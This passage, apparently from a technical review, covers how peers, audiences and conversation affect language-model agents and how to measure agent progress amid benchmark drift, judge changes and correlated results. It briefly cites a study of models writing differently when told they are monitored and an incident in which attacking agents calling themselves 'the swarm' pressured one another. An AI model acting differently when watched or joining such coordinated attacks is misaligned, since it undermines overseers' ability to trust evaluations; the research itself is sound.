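Audiences do change how models write. For *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. The agents wrote the longest messages when their instructions described an audience of university researchers who weren't monitoring them. Their vocabulary became more varied over a debate in every condition reported, but the increase was larger when people were monitoring them (about 24%) than when the audience wasn't (17.7%). Measures of vocabulary variety usually fall as texts get longer, so the smaller increase may partly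 reflect the longer messages. The study didn't measure accuracy.

*Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) studied rival agents that made forecasts from news. Its competition also included unequal information, rewards, reflection on opponents and the elimination of weak agents, so any gain could come from one of these features rather than from having a rival.

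A short search of preprints found no experiment in which researchers told an agent only that a rival or an audience exists and then measured its success on ordinary agent tasks. Such an experiment would be simple but would need many runs. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, detecting a change of five percentage points takes about 1,500 runs with a sentence mentioning the rival or audience and 1,500 with a neutral sentence of the same length (15.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²), or somewhat fewer if both groups attempt the same tasks.

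### Showing an agent its peers' answers

There is much more evidence on how agents respond when they can see others' answers. Most of the experiments are modeled on the work of the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Many people repeated the actors' answer.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this for language models with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly on reasoning. Each of 11 models first answered alone, then again after seeing the answers of six other agents. The table shows how often five of the models gave a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly alone:

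| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right in earlier rounds, wrong now | Peers wrong in earlier rounds, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The last column shows the opposite of conformity. An agent that learns to distrust its peers can do worse than one that never saw them. Here the peers gave the right answer in the final round after several rounds of bad ones, and the model chose something else, even though it would have answered correctly alone. On average, the five models lost 47.2% of their correct answers this way, compared with 23.5% when the peers were simply wrong.

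These rates may be somewhat too high because they include switches from right to wrong that would have happened if the model had answered alone a second time.

Longer context can't explain all of the effect. Weng and colleagues varied how many of the six peers agreed but always included six answers, so the prompt stayed about the same length. When the number who agreed fell from six to three, Llama 3 70B's rate in the last column fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. Their finding that more rounds of discussion increase the effect is harder to interpret, because every round also adds text.

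Seeing other agents' answers can also raise an agent's score. When its peers were right, Qwen2 72B corrected 56.1% of the answers it had got wrong alone. An agent that solves 40% of tasks alone and corrects 56% of its failures after finding another run's solutions would score about 74%. The smaller Qwen2 7B corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when its peers were right and abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong, so its score with peers present depended mostly on whether they were right.

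Newer models still conform, though the rates depend heavily on the question. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models on nine tasks with correct answers. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched from their own answer to it in 13.3% of trials on average. One small model had a rate of 40.8%, and without it the average is about 10.8%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the overall rate to 6.7%.

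The 13.3% is not directly comparable with the 23.5% in the earlier study, because Soffer and colleagues counted only switches to the answer that the peers gave and used different questions and models. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that newer models are more independent.

The peers' labels affected conformity even when their answers stayed the same. Conformity was 16.7% when peers were described as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were described as members of another. Some groups were identified only by meaningless colours. Changing the label barely changes the length of the prompt, so the difference is good evidence that models react to what the text says about their peers.

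The most recent models follow peers when they have only a slight preference between the alternatives. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. It then chose between candidate words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten invented participants had all chosen the word it had used less often.

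With ten participants, the models' use of the participants' word rose by 49 percentage points when it was a word the models had often used themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten changed the average shifts by less than three points. The increase for plausible words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

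These sentences have no single right answer, so the shifts aren't a loss of accuracy. They suggest that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding could matter for agents when several options look reasonable. For example, two repairs to the login code may look equally good when only one passes the hidden tests, so a peer's choice could decide the result. A strong model may also follow peers on a question with a clear answer, as GPT-5.4 did when two auditors supposedly agreed on the wrong code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't adopt that code in any condition.

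All of these experiments end with a single answer, and none has an agent use tools over many steps after seeing a peer's work. An agent that can run the tests might discover that a copied repair is wrong and recover, or it might waste most of its time on that repair first.

### Letting agents converse

A conversation adds far more text than a list of answers, and the agent writes much of it. Zheng and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on the effect of this text. They gave each of eight copies of Qwen3-122B a private document about how to divide a budget. In one version the budget was a $10 million community grant, and in the other it was a $5 million fund to help a company adopt AI. Half of the documents favoured one set of priorities, and half favoured another.

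The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, in two separate groups of four. Each copy wrote 90 messages and received 90. Before and after, it filled in a short personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets. The questionnaire gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits, such as extraversion and openness. The outcome was the total movement:

movement = sum over five traits of |score after − score before|

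For example, one copy's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5, while its other scores stayed the same, so its movement was 1.5.

There were two important comparison groups. In one, the copies received the same documents but had no conversation. In the other, each copy wrote 90 private notes about the budget, with no partner and no mention of one. These are the average movements:

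| What happened between the questionnaires | Community grant | AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (8 runs of eight copies) | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Solitary writing (5 runs) | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Nothing (5 runs) | 0.762 | 0.713 |

The scores of copies that did nothing still changed by about 0.7 points because the model's answers vary by chance. Conversation added 0.917 points in the first scenario and 0.912 in the second, or about 0.18 points per trait.

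This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues treated each run of eight copies as one observation, giving 13 observations per comparison. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 runs had no conversation. In the grant scenario, only the true assignment gives a difference as large as the one observed, so p is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the other scenario, five assignments do, so p is 0.0039.

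Solitary writing produced about three quarters of the same shift. It added a significant 0.688 and 0.713 points compared with doing nothing. Conversation added only another 0.230 and 0.200 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Producing and rereading a lot of text about a budget is therefore enough to cause most of the effect, even without another agent.

The remaining difference could still be real, because it goes in the same direction in both scenarios. The published run averages give a combined difference of about 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 30 runs of each kind. The matching was also imperfect, because it covered the number of messages but not their length.

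The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Copies that received no document and had no conversation moved more than copies that only read a document. Compared with the copies that had neither, the effect of the documents and conversation together is 0.49 and 0.65 points (p = 0.03 and 0.05). This baseline is less reliable than the main one because it had only three runs per scenario.

In tests of five other models, conversation clearly increased movement in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini, and in one scenario for Llama-4-Scout. GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no effect, and GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire nearly at random. These tests had no solitary writing group, so they can't show how much of the increase depended on having a partner.

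None of this shows a change in capability. A model may give different answers about extraversion and still repair code as well as before. The budgets also changed, but the task had no correct budget. In the closest thing to a test of skill, the copies predicted one another's budgets. In the grant scenario, their average error was 4.18 percentage points for members of their own group and 7.10 for the others. But they had talked only with their own group, so the smaller error may come from better information rather than greater skill.

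Zheng and colleagues leave effects on capability to future work. An evaluator could test for them by giving the same coding tasks to copies of an agent that had first conversed, written alone or done nothing, and comparing their success. The search found no such study. Incident reports don't answer the question either. According to Soffer and colleagues, the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face began to call themselves "the swarm" and put strong pressure on one another to conform, but this doesn't show whether each agent became better or worse at its own work.

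### Do agents get worse over long interactions?

The figures that seem to answer this question most directly come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which simulated 847 invented workflows without running any agents. In the simulation, the success rate of agents working together falls from 87.3% to 50.6% once their behaviour has become unstable, and the first signs of instability appear after a median of 73 interactions. These results follow from the assumptions Rath built into the simulation.

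The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classifies the simulated systems as stable or unstable using an index that includes their error patterns and how often people have to step in. Systems that score badly will tend to complete fewer tasks almost by definition.

Long interactions may well make agents perform worse. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues (2025) in which models became less reliable over conversations with many turns. Solitary writing changed questionnaire answers almost as much as conversation did, so a study of long teamwork would need to include single agents that work for just as long. Otherwise, researchers could easily attribute a decline to the other agents when it would also happen to an agent working alone.

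## How can a change in the agent be told from a change in the test?

Servers, websites, scaffolds and scorers can change between two tests of an agent. To know whether a new checkpoint is better than an old one, an evaluator has to work out how much of the difference in score came from these changes. The most direct way is to test the old checkpoint again alongside the new one.

### Anchor models

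An anchor model is an unchanged model that evaluators retest at each date to see how far the test itself has moved. Suppose an old checkpoint scored 48% in August and a new one scores 54% in November, so the new one looks six points better. But when the evaluator reruns the old checkpoint in November, it scores 51%. The old checkpoint hasn't changed, so three of the six points come from the test. The general formula is:

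change in agent = (new model now − old model then) − (anchor now − anchor then)

Here the old checkpoint is its own anchor, so the calculation is (54 − 48) − (51 − 48) = 3. The August score of 48 cancels out, leaving the difference between the two November scores, 54 − 51.

Chance affects these scores too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the median standard deviation between full runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A three-point gain based on one run of each checkpoint could therefore easily be due to chance.

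The formula assumes that drift changed both models' scores by the same number of points. An evaluator who only wants to know which checkpoint does better under November's conditions can compare the November scores without this assumption. They need the assumption to claim that the new checkpoint would also have been three points better in August, or to use a third model as the anchor.

### When drift affects two models differently

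Suppose 10% of the tasks were broken in August and the benchmark's developers repaired them by November. An agent that solves 50% of the working tasks gains five points from the repairs, while one that solves 80% gains eight. If the weaker agent is the anchor, the correction removes only five of the stronger agent's eight points.

Leaked answers can cause a larger error. If the answers became public in September, the new checkpoint may have learned them in training, but the old one can't have. Rerunning the old checkpoint without web access will then show no drift, and the leak will look like a gain in ability. An anchor can't solve this problem, so the evaluator needs some unpublished tasks.

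The best evidence on whether drift is equal comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and can vote that both are bad. The study used only models whose versions were supposed to stay fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, so the arrival of new voters can't explain the whole rise.

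Chen and colleagues then corrected each model's trend using only votes on pairs that didn't include that model. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Four models still had a significant trend, three upward and one downward, so most, but not all, of the drift was shared across models. Choices between the two answers were more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. These were ratings of chat answers, so agent tests with automatic scorers may drift differently.

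### When the old model has been withdrawn

If a company withdraws the old checkpoint before November, the evaluator can use a third model that also ran in August. Suppose this model scored 40% in August and 43% in November. The estimated gain is again three points, (54 − 48) − (43 − 40), but it combines four noisy scores instead of two. With one run per score, the standard error rises from 2.1 points to 3.0.

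If the evaluator saved the old agent's work, they can also regrade it with the current scorer. This shows whether the scorer has changed, but not whether the servers or websites have. If no model from August is still available, the evaluator should report the two results separately, without claiming that the difference measures progress.

It is safer to test several anchor models at each date in case one is withdrawn, including at least one with downloadable weights that the evaluator can keep and run on their own machines. If the anchors' scores change by different amounts, the assumption of equal drift is probably wrong. The anchors should also score well away from 0% and 100%, because a model that already solves every task can't score higher if the test becomes easier.

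### Checking that the anchor is unchanged

A hosted model used as an anchor can change even if its name doesn't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model name, yet at the low reasoning setting, the model's average reasoning text fell from 279 characters to zero. With reasoning switched off, the effect of answer order roughly halved, while the effect of rewording the question stayed the same to three decimal places.

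The study couldn't identify the cause, but a company can change the software that serves a model without changing its weights. An agent that stops reasoning before it acts could do much worse on a long task, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the test had become harder. The effect of wording stayed the same, which also shows that one stable measurement is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

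*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. With the same dated version of GPT-4o and the same protocol, a measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced model update. A fault in the experiment's software could also have produced eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked the protocol and the model name.

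Evaluators can check a hosted model cheaply if the provider reveals the probabilities of its next token. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a tiny prompt and looks for shifts in these probabilities. It costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a similarly accurate method that uses benchmark questions. Hourly checks of 189 model connections over four months suggested that undisclosed changes are common. A shift in the probabilities is a reason to rerun the anchor, because the shift alone doesn't show that the model has become better or worse.

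### Spreading runs over several days

Even with an unchanged model, some days may produce higher scores than others. Call one complete run through the benchmark a pass. If an evaluator does R passes on each of D days, the variance of the average score is:

variance of the mean = σ_day²/D + σ_pass²/(D × R)

Here σ_day is the standard deviation between days and σ_pass is the standard deviation between passes on the same day. All passes on one day share that day's effect, so only more days can average it out. With invented values of 2 points for σ_day and 1.5 for σ_pass, ten passes can give very different standard errors:

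| Schedule | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes on one day | √(4/1 + 2.25/10) | 2.1 points |
| Two passes on each of five days | √(4/5 + 2.25/10) | 1.0 points |
| One pass on each of ten days | √(4/10 + 2.25/10) | 0.8 points |

Even a thousand passes on one day would leave a standard error of 2.0 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) found a similar limit when the same tasks are repeated. In its tests of 16 models on 99 coding problems, extra runs could narrow confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

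The variation between runs can be much larger than 1.5 points. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use with 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this variation came from the scorer, which wrote new grading criteria for every run.

To estimate σ_day, the evaluator can run the anchor twice a day for a few weeks. The variance of the daily averages should be about σ_day² + σ_pass²/2, so subtracting σ_pass²/2 gives an estimate of σ_day². If that estimate is close to zero, the evaluator can do all the passes on one day. The formula also assumes that days are independent. A server problem that lasts a week would affect all five days of a Monday-to-Friday test, and in that case spreading the passes over several weeks would work better.

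### Alternating the models

Running the old model on Monday and the new one on Tuesday mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the days, as happened in the flight-delay study. If both models run on the same days, any effect the days have on both cancels out.

Suppose, with the invented values above, that each model gets two passes on each of five days. If the models run in different weeks, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.4 points (√(2 × 1.025)). If they alternate on the same five days, which is known as interleaving, and each day affects both equally, the standard error falls to 0.7 points (√(2 × 0.225)) with the same number of passes.

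The order within a day matters too, because a model that always runs in the morning may get faster servers. The evaluator can divide the test into blocks, each with one pass of every model, and draw a random order for each block in advance. Shuffling all the passes together is less reliable, since one model could by chance get most of its passes early in the week. Running the models at the same time also removes differences in time of day, but it only works if they don't slow each other down or compete for memory.

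A poor testing order is hard to fix after the data are collected. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* collected its main data one question format at a time, so changes over time were mixed up with differences between formats. The paper acknowledges that it could not properly check for drift within these data, and recommends interleaving the formats in future studies.

### What a shared random seed controls

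Evaluators sometimes give both models the same random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses, to make a comparison fairer. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers test agents' tools and skills, Zhang (2026) warns that a shared seed doesn't necessarily make two runs similar. Once the models write different words, the same random numbers apply to different choices.

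Setting a seed for the model's word choices doesn't control random events in the environment, such as what a simulated customer says. It also doesn't control server load or the rounding differences that arise when servers process requests together. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that commercial model services seldom guarantee the same output for the same seed. Zhang therefore recommends stating whether a test also controls randomness in the environment and the servers.

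Sharing a seed doesn't change either agent's average score over many seeds, but it can change how often their results differ. Suppose the old and new agents each solve a task half of the time. If their runs are independent, the old agent passes and the new one fails in 25% of pairs. If the seed makes them pass and fail together, this never happens, and if it makes one pass whenever the other fails, it happens in 50% of pairs. The agents are equally good in all three cases, so the number of tasks that only the old agent passes is weak evidence on its own that the new agent is worse.

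Repeating each task a few times doesn't solve this problem. If the evaluator runs two such agents independently three times per task, the new one will do worse than the old one on about 34% of tasks by chance alone. Adding tasks only makes the evaluator more confident in this misleading figure.

### Keeping the test fixed

An anchor measures drift, but preventing it is better where possible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a test that runs in fixed containers without network access, and includes a dated log of changes. In February 2026 Epoch added two scaffolds and corrected how it counted tokens. In March it changed how newer OpenAI models receive their tools, raised the version number to 2.0.3 and said it didn't expect existing scores to change. A reader who sees a jump in scores can check whether it coincides with one of these updates.

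For web tasks, the evaluator can save copies of the websites and give every agent the same ones. The copies don't change, but they become outdated, and an agent may fail because it follows a link to a page that wasn't saved. Running the anchor on both the copies and the live web helps the evaluator find the source of a change. If the anchor's score falls only on the live web, changes to the websites are the likely cause. If it falls on both, the evaluator should first check the servers, the scaffold and the anchor.

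Some scaffolds tell the model today's date, so the prompt changes every day, which can affect results. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) compared prompts that differed only in the date and found that the date affected which questions models answered correctly. For all the models except the Llama ones, moving the date by one day changed about as many answers as moving it further. Gains and losses can cancel out in the average score, but they still add noise to comparisons on single tasks. Evaluators can avoid this by using the same date in every run, unless the task uses the live web, where a false date could confuse the agent.

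### Replacing a judge

Many tests use a language model as the judge, and companies replace these models often. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. Before switching, an evaluator should have the old and new judges score the same saved work. Any difference in scores must then come from the judges, including random variation in their scoring.

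Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tried this with three pairs of open models that scored machine-learning research proposals. The three changes call for different responses:

| Change of judge | Main effect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | About 0.3 standard deviations more lenient | Adjust the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Changed the order of the proposals | Rescore old work, or keep the old judge |
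| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Gemma case shows how correcting scores with an anchor can make an error worse. The new judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. If a judge changed like this in an agent test, a weak anchor's score would fall while a strong new agent's score rose. The correction would then add points to a score that was already too high. The old and new judges should therefore both score the same set of weak, middling and strong work.

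Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before each switch to a new judge model. For a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check correctly showed that scores needed adjusting, but the size of the shift depended on the sample. The new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the 48 test proposals and 0.73 stricter on a larger set. The two judges disagreed about whether a proposal met the acceptance threshold in 33% of cases, and adjusting the scores reduced this only to 19%. Scoring a small set of proposals with both judges can reveal the type of change, but borderline results need rescoring.

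Keeping the same judge doesn't remove all variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two versions of Claude Sonnet changed 5.2% and 3.6% of their own verdicts when they judged the same items again.

### Repeated monitoring and false alarms

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, both in monthly monitoring and when a developer tests often during training. A company that tests an unchanged agent once a month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent.

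A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better than separate tests at finding small changes that last. The idea dates from 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how methods of this kind can monitor language models. Suppose an anchor's baseline score is 50% and its weekly average has a standard error of one point. To look for a fall of about one point, the evaluator follows these steps:

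1. Subtract the week's score from 50 to get the shortfall.
2. Subtract an allowance of half a point, which is half the fall they want to detect.
3. Add the result to last week's sum, and replace any negative sum with zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds 4.

In this invented example, the score falls after week 3:

| Week | Score | Shortfall minus 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
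| 2 | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 50.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 48.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 48.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 48.3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

No single score is two standard errors below the baseline, so separate weekly tests at the 5% level would have missed the fall. The chart raises an alarm in week 7. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the fall probably began in week 4. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises, such as those caused by leaked answers.

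A higher alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. According to standard tables for independent, normally distributed scores, a pair of such charts with a limit of 4 gives a false alarm every 168 weeks on average and takes about 8 weeks to detect a one-point change. With a limit of 5, false alarms come every 465 weeks on average, and detection takes about 10 weeks. The extra two weeks seem acceptable for an agent already in use, but probably not when the charts track a dangerous capability.

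The baseline also has to be accurate. If it is wrong by half a point, the charts give a false alarm about every 27 weeks instead of every 168. The evaluator should therefore measure the baseline over many more passes than a normal weekly check uses, and measure it again after any deliberate change to the test.

Another sequential method treats monitoring as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each test that the score will be below the baseline. With scores between 0 and 1, each result multiplies the money by:

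1 + λ × (baseline − score)

Here λ is the size of the bet. If the average score hasn't changed, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm at 20 units therefore limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. The drawback is again delay. With a baseline of 0.6, scores of 0.5 and λ = 1, the money grows by 10% per test and takes 32 tests to reach 20 units.

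*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this method to tell a change in a judge from a change in the product it grades. The judge regularly rescored a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. The product can't affect those answers, so a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the judge changed. When one Gemini model replaced another as the judge, the betting method detected the change in 97% of simulated monitoring runs on one dataset and 83% on another. A method similar to CUSUM detected it in only 8% and 40%. Both methods kept false alarms below 10%, whereas a standard test repeated after every new score gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs without any change.

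The fixed answers need frequent checks. On the first dataset, with 200 fixed answers and one check for every five new items, Li's method never attributed a large simulated change in the judge to the product. With 50 answers and one check for every 20 items, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for the product went off first.

### What to record about time

Readers can't tell drift from progress if a report gives only the month of publication. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of successive model releases, lists the exact model revision, question sample, prompt template and output settings behind each score. *ContextEcho* (2026) gives a range of collection dates for each model but states that the downloaded revision of one open model was not recorded.

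A model's name and version do not always show whether the model has changed. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) lists dated versions for OpenAI's models but found none for Anthropic's or Google's, so it treats its results for Anthropic's and Google's models as applying only to the dates the models were accessed. The changes in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o suggest that results for all hosted models should be treated this way.

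At a minimum, a report should include the following, shown here with invented entries for the November test:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates and hours of the runs | November 2–6, 2026, 08:00–20:00 UTC |
| Schedule | Two passes per model per day, in random order |
| Models | Exact checkpoint names, host and reasoning setting |
| Date given to the model | August 3, 2026, in every run |
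| Test software | Versions of the benchmark, scaffold and container |
| Outside data | Website copies saved on July 28, 2026 |
| Scoring | Judge version; outcomes read and scored on November 7 |
| Anchor | 48% in August, 51% in November |
| Changes since the last test | Four broken tasks repaired on October 9 |

The report should give both the new checkpoint's raw score of 54% and the corrected gain of three points. A reader who doubts that the repairs helped both checkpoints equally can then make a different correction.

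## How should results be compared and counted when agents interact?

An evaluator who tests 40 groups of eight agents gets 320 results, but these may provide much less evidence than 320 independent runs. Agents that read each other's messages can copy the same good idea or the same mistake, so results within a group tend to be alike. The evaluator has to account for this similarity when estimating the score's precision. Finding out whether the other agents raised or lowered the score requires an experiment with the right comparison groups.

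### The group as one observation

Zheng and colleagues argue that a group of agents with a shared history should count as one observation, however many agents it contains. In one scenario from their questionnaire data, some copies of a model had read a document and talked, while others had done neither. Analyzing the agents individually gave p = 0.002, while comparing whole groups, eight against three, gave p = 0.0545, just above the usual threshold. The estimated effect was the same in both analyses, but they used different statistical tests, so the way of counting may not explain the whole change in p.

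The design effect is the factor by which dependence between observations inflates the variance of an average. For groups of m agents, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if they always get the same result. In the variance of a group's average, each agent's own variance contributes the 1 in the formula, and its correlations with the m − 1 other agents contribute (m − 1)ρ.

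The highest correlation Zheng and colleagues estimated was 0.129. With eight agents per group, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.129, or about 1.9. The 320 agents then provide as much information as about 168 independent ones, and the standard error is 38% larger than it would be if all 320 were independent.

This correlation may not apply to other tests, because the estimates ranged from −0.079 to 0.129 and describe changes in questionnaire answers rather than success at tasks. The correlation can also be negative, as when two agents compete for the last ticket on a flight. One succeeds only if the other fails, so their average varies less than that of two independent agents.

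Adding agents to existing groups provides little more information. With a correlation of 0.129, enlarging the 40 groups from eight agents to 100 would raise the effective number of agents only from 168 to about 290, and no group size could raise it above 310 (40/0.129). Dividing the same 4,000 agents into 500 groups of eight would give an effective number of about 2,100.

Even a small correlation matters in a large group. At ρ = 0.01, 1,000 agents have a design effect of 11. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during OpenAI's July evaluation are therefore best treated as one observation of how such a population behaves.

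### How dependence changes pass^k

Dependence can change the chance that several agents all succeed, even if it leaves each agent's success rate the same. Suppose each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time:

| How the three results are related | All three succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| Always the same | 60% | 60% |
| Never all succeed or all fail | 0% | 100% |

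The average success rate is 60% in every row. A company that needs three consecutive correct results would much prefer agents that succeed and fail together. For a dangerous task where one success is enough, agents that fail separately are more worrying.

The observed pass^3 of three connected agents is still useful if the company will run them as a connected group. To estimate pass^3 for three separate groups working on the same task, the evaluator has to take one result from each group.

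### Standard errors for connected agents

Clustered standard errors allow for dependence within groups without assuming that every pair of agents has the same correlation. Miller recommends them for test questions that come in related groups, and the same formula works for agents:

clustered SE = √( SE² + C/n² )

SE is the ordinary standard error and n is the number of agents. To get C, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each agent's score, multiplies the two differences for each pair of agents in the same group, adds up the products and doubles the total. If group members tend to succeed and fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error rises.

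Suppose ten groups of eight agents have 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1 successes. That is 48 out of 80, or 60%, but the groups differ far more than groups of independent agents would.

| Method | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count 80 separate agents | 5.5 points | 49% to 71% |
| Miller's clustered formula | 9.7 points | 41% to 79% |
| Clustered, corrected for having only ten groups | 10.2 points | 37% to 83% |

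The last row uses two adjustments from *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists. The first multiplies the variance by 10/9, the number of groups divided by one less than that number. The second extends the interval 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, because ten groups give only a rough estimate of how much groups vary.

The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test. He recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

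Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the data, on benchmark tasks that come from shared sources. Its 95% intervals should contain the true score 95% of the time, but they did so only 85% of the time with 100 mathematics problems from ten templates and 53% of the time with 40 SWE-bench tasks from two code repositories. With tasks from a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because differences between groups can't be estimated from one group.

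Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, also found that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals in small simulated tests. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured this model because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. In further simulations where its assumptions didn't match the data, it still generally did at least as well as the standard methods.

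MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely using a wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of deviations, with the same flip applied to everything in a group. They also suggest randomisation tests, which compare the observed difference with the differences from other possible assignments of groups to conditions. With three groups per condition, a randomisation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide six groups in half. With four per condition, the minimum is about 0.03.

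Another remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier tests. Qiu widened ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data. For single-attempt scores, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time, even when the tasks came from only one or two repositories. Coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, a kind of score safety evaluators often care about. Qiu also grouped tasks rather than agents, and a correlation estimated from one team of agents may not apply to a team with different tools or ways of communicating.

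Groups may also share tasks. If all 40 groups attempt the same 20 bugs, results on the same bug will be alike across groups. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering for such cases. It adds the variance calculated by group to the variance calculated by task, then subtracts the part counted in both. They warn that its theory is less developed than the theory for one-way clustering.

### Direct and spillover effects

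A high correlation within groups doesn't show that the agents influenced each other. Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the design effect closely predicted how much scores varied, although the problems in a group had no known common source. Agents in a group may likewise get similar results because they share an easy task or a slow server. To measure influence, the evaluator has to change what the other agents do.

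In most experiments, researchers assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) develops a framework for cases where it does, such as infectious diseases, where a vaccine can protect unvaccinated people because their vaccinated neighbours are less likely to infect them.

In this framework, each agent's outcome depends on its own condition and on the conditions of the others in its group. Suppose ten agents repair separate copies of a program and can all read a message board. Some are posters, which can also write on the board, and the rest are readers. Y(1, a) is the average success rate of posters when a share a of the agents can post, and Y(0, a) is the rate for readers. The main effects are:

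direct effect = Y(1, a) − Y(0, a)

spillover effect = Y(0, a) − Y(0, 0)

total effect = Y(1, a) − Y(0, 0)

The direct effect is how much an agent's result changes when its own condition changes and the other agents' conditions stay the same. The spillover effect is how much its result changes when the other agents' conditions change and it remains a reader. The total effect is the sum of the two.

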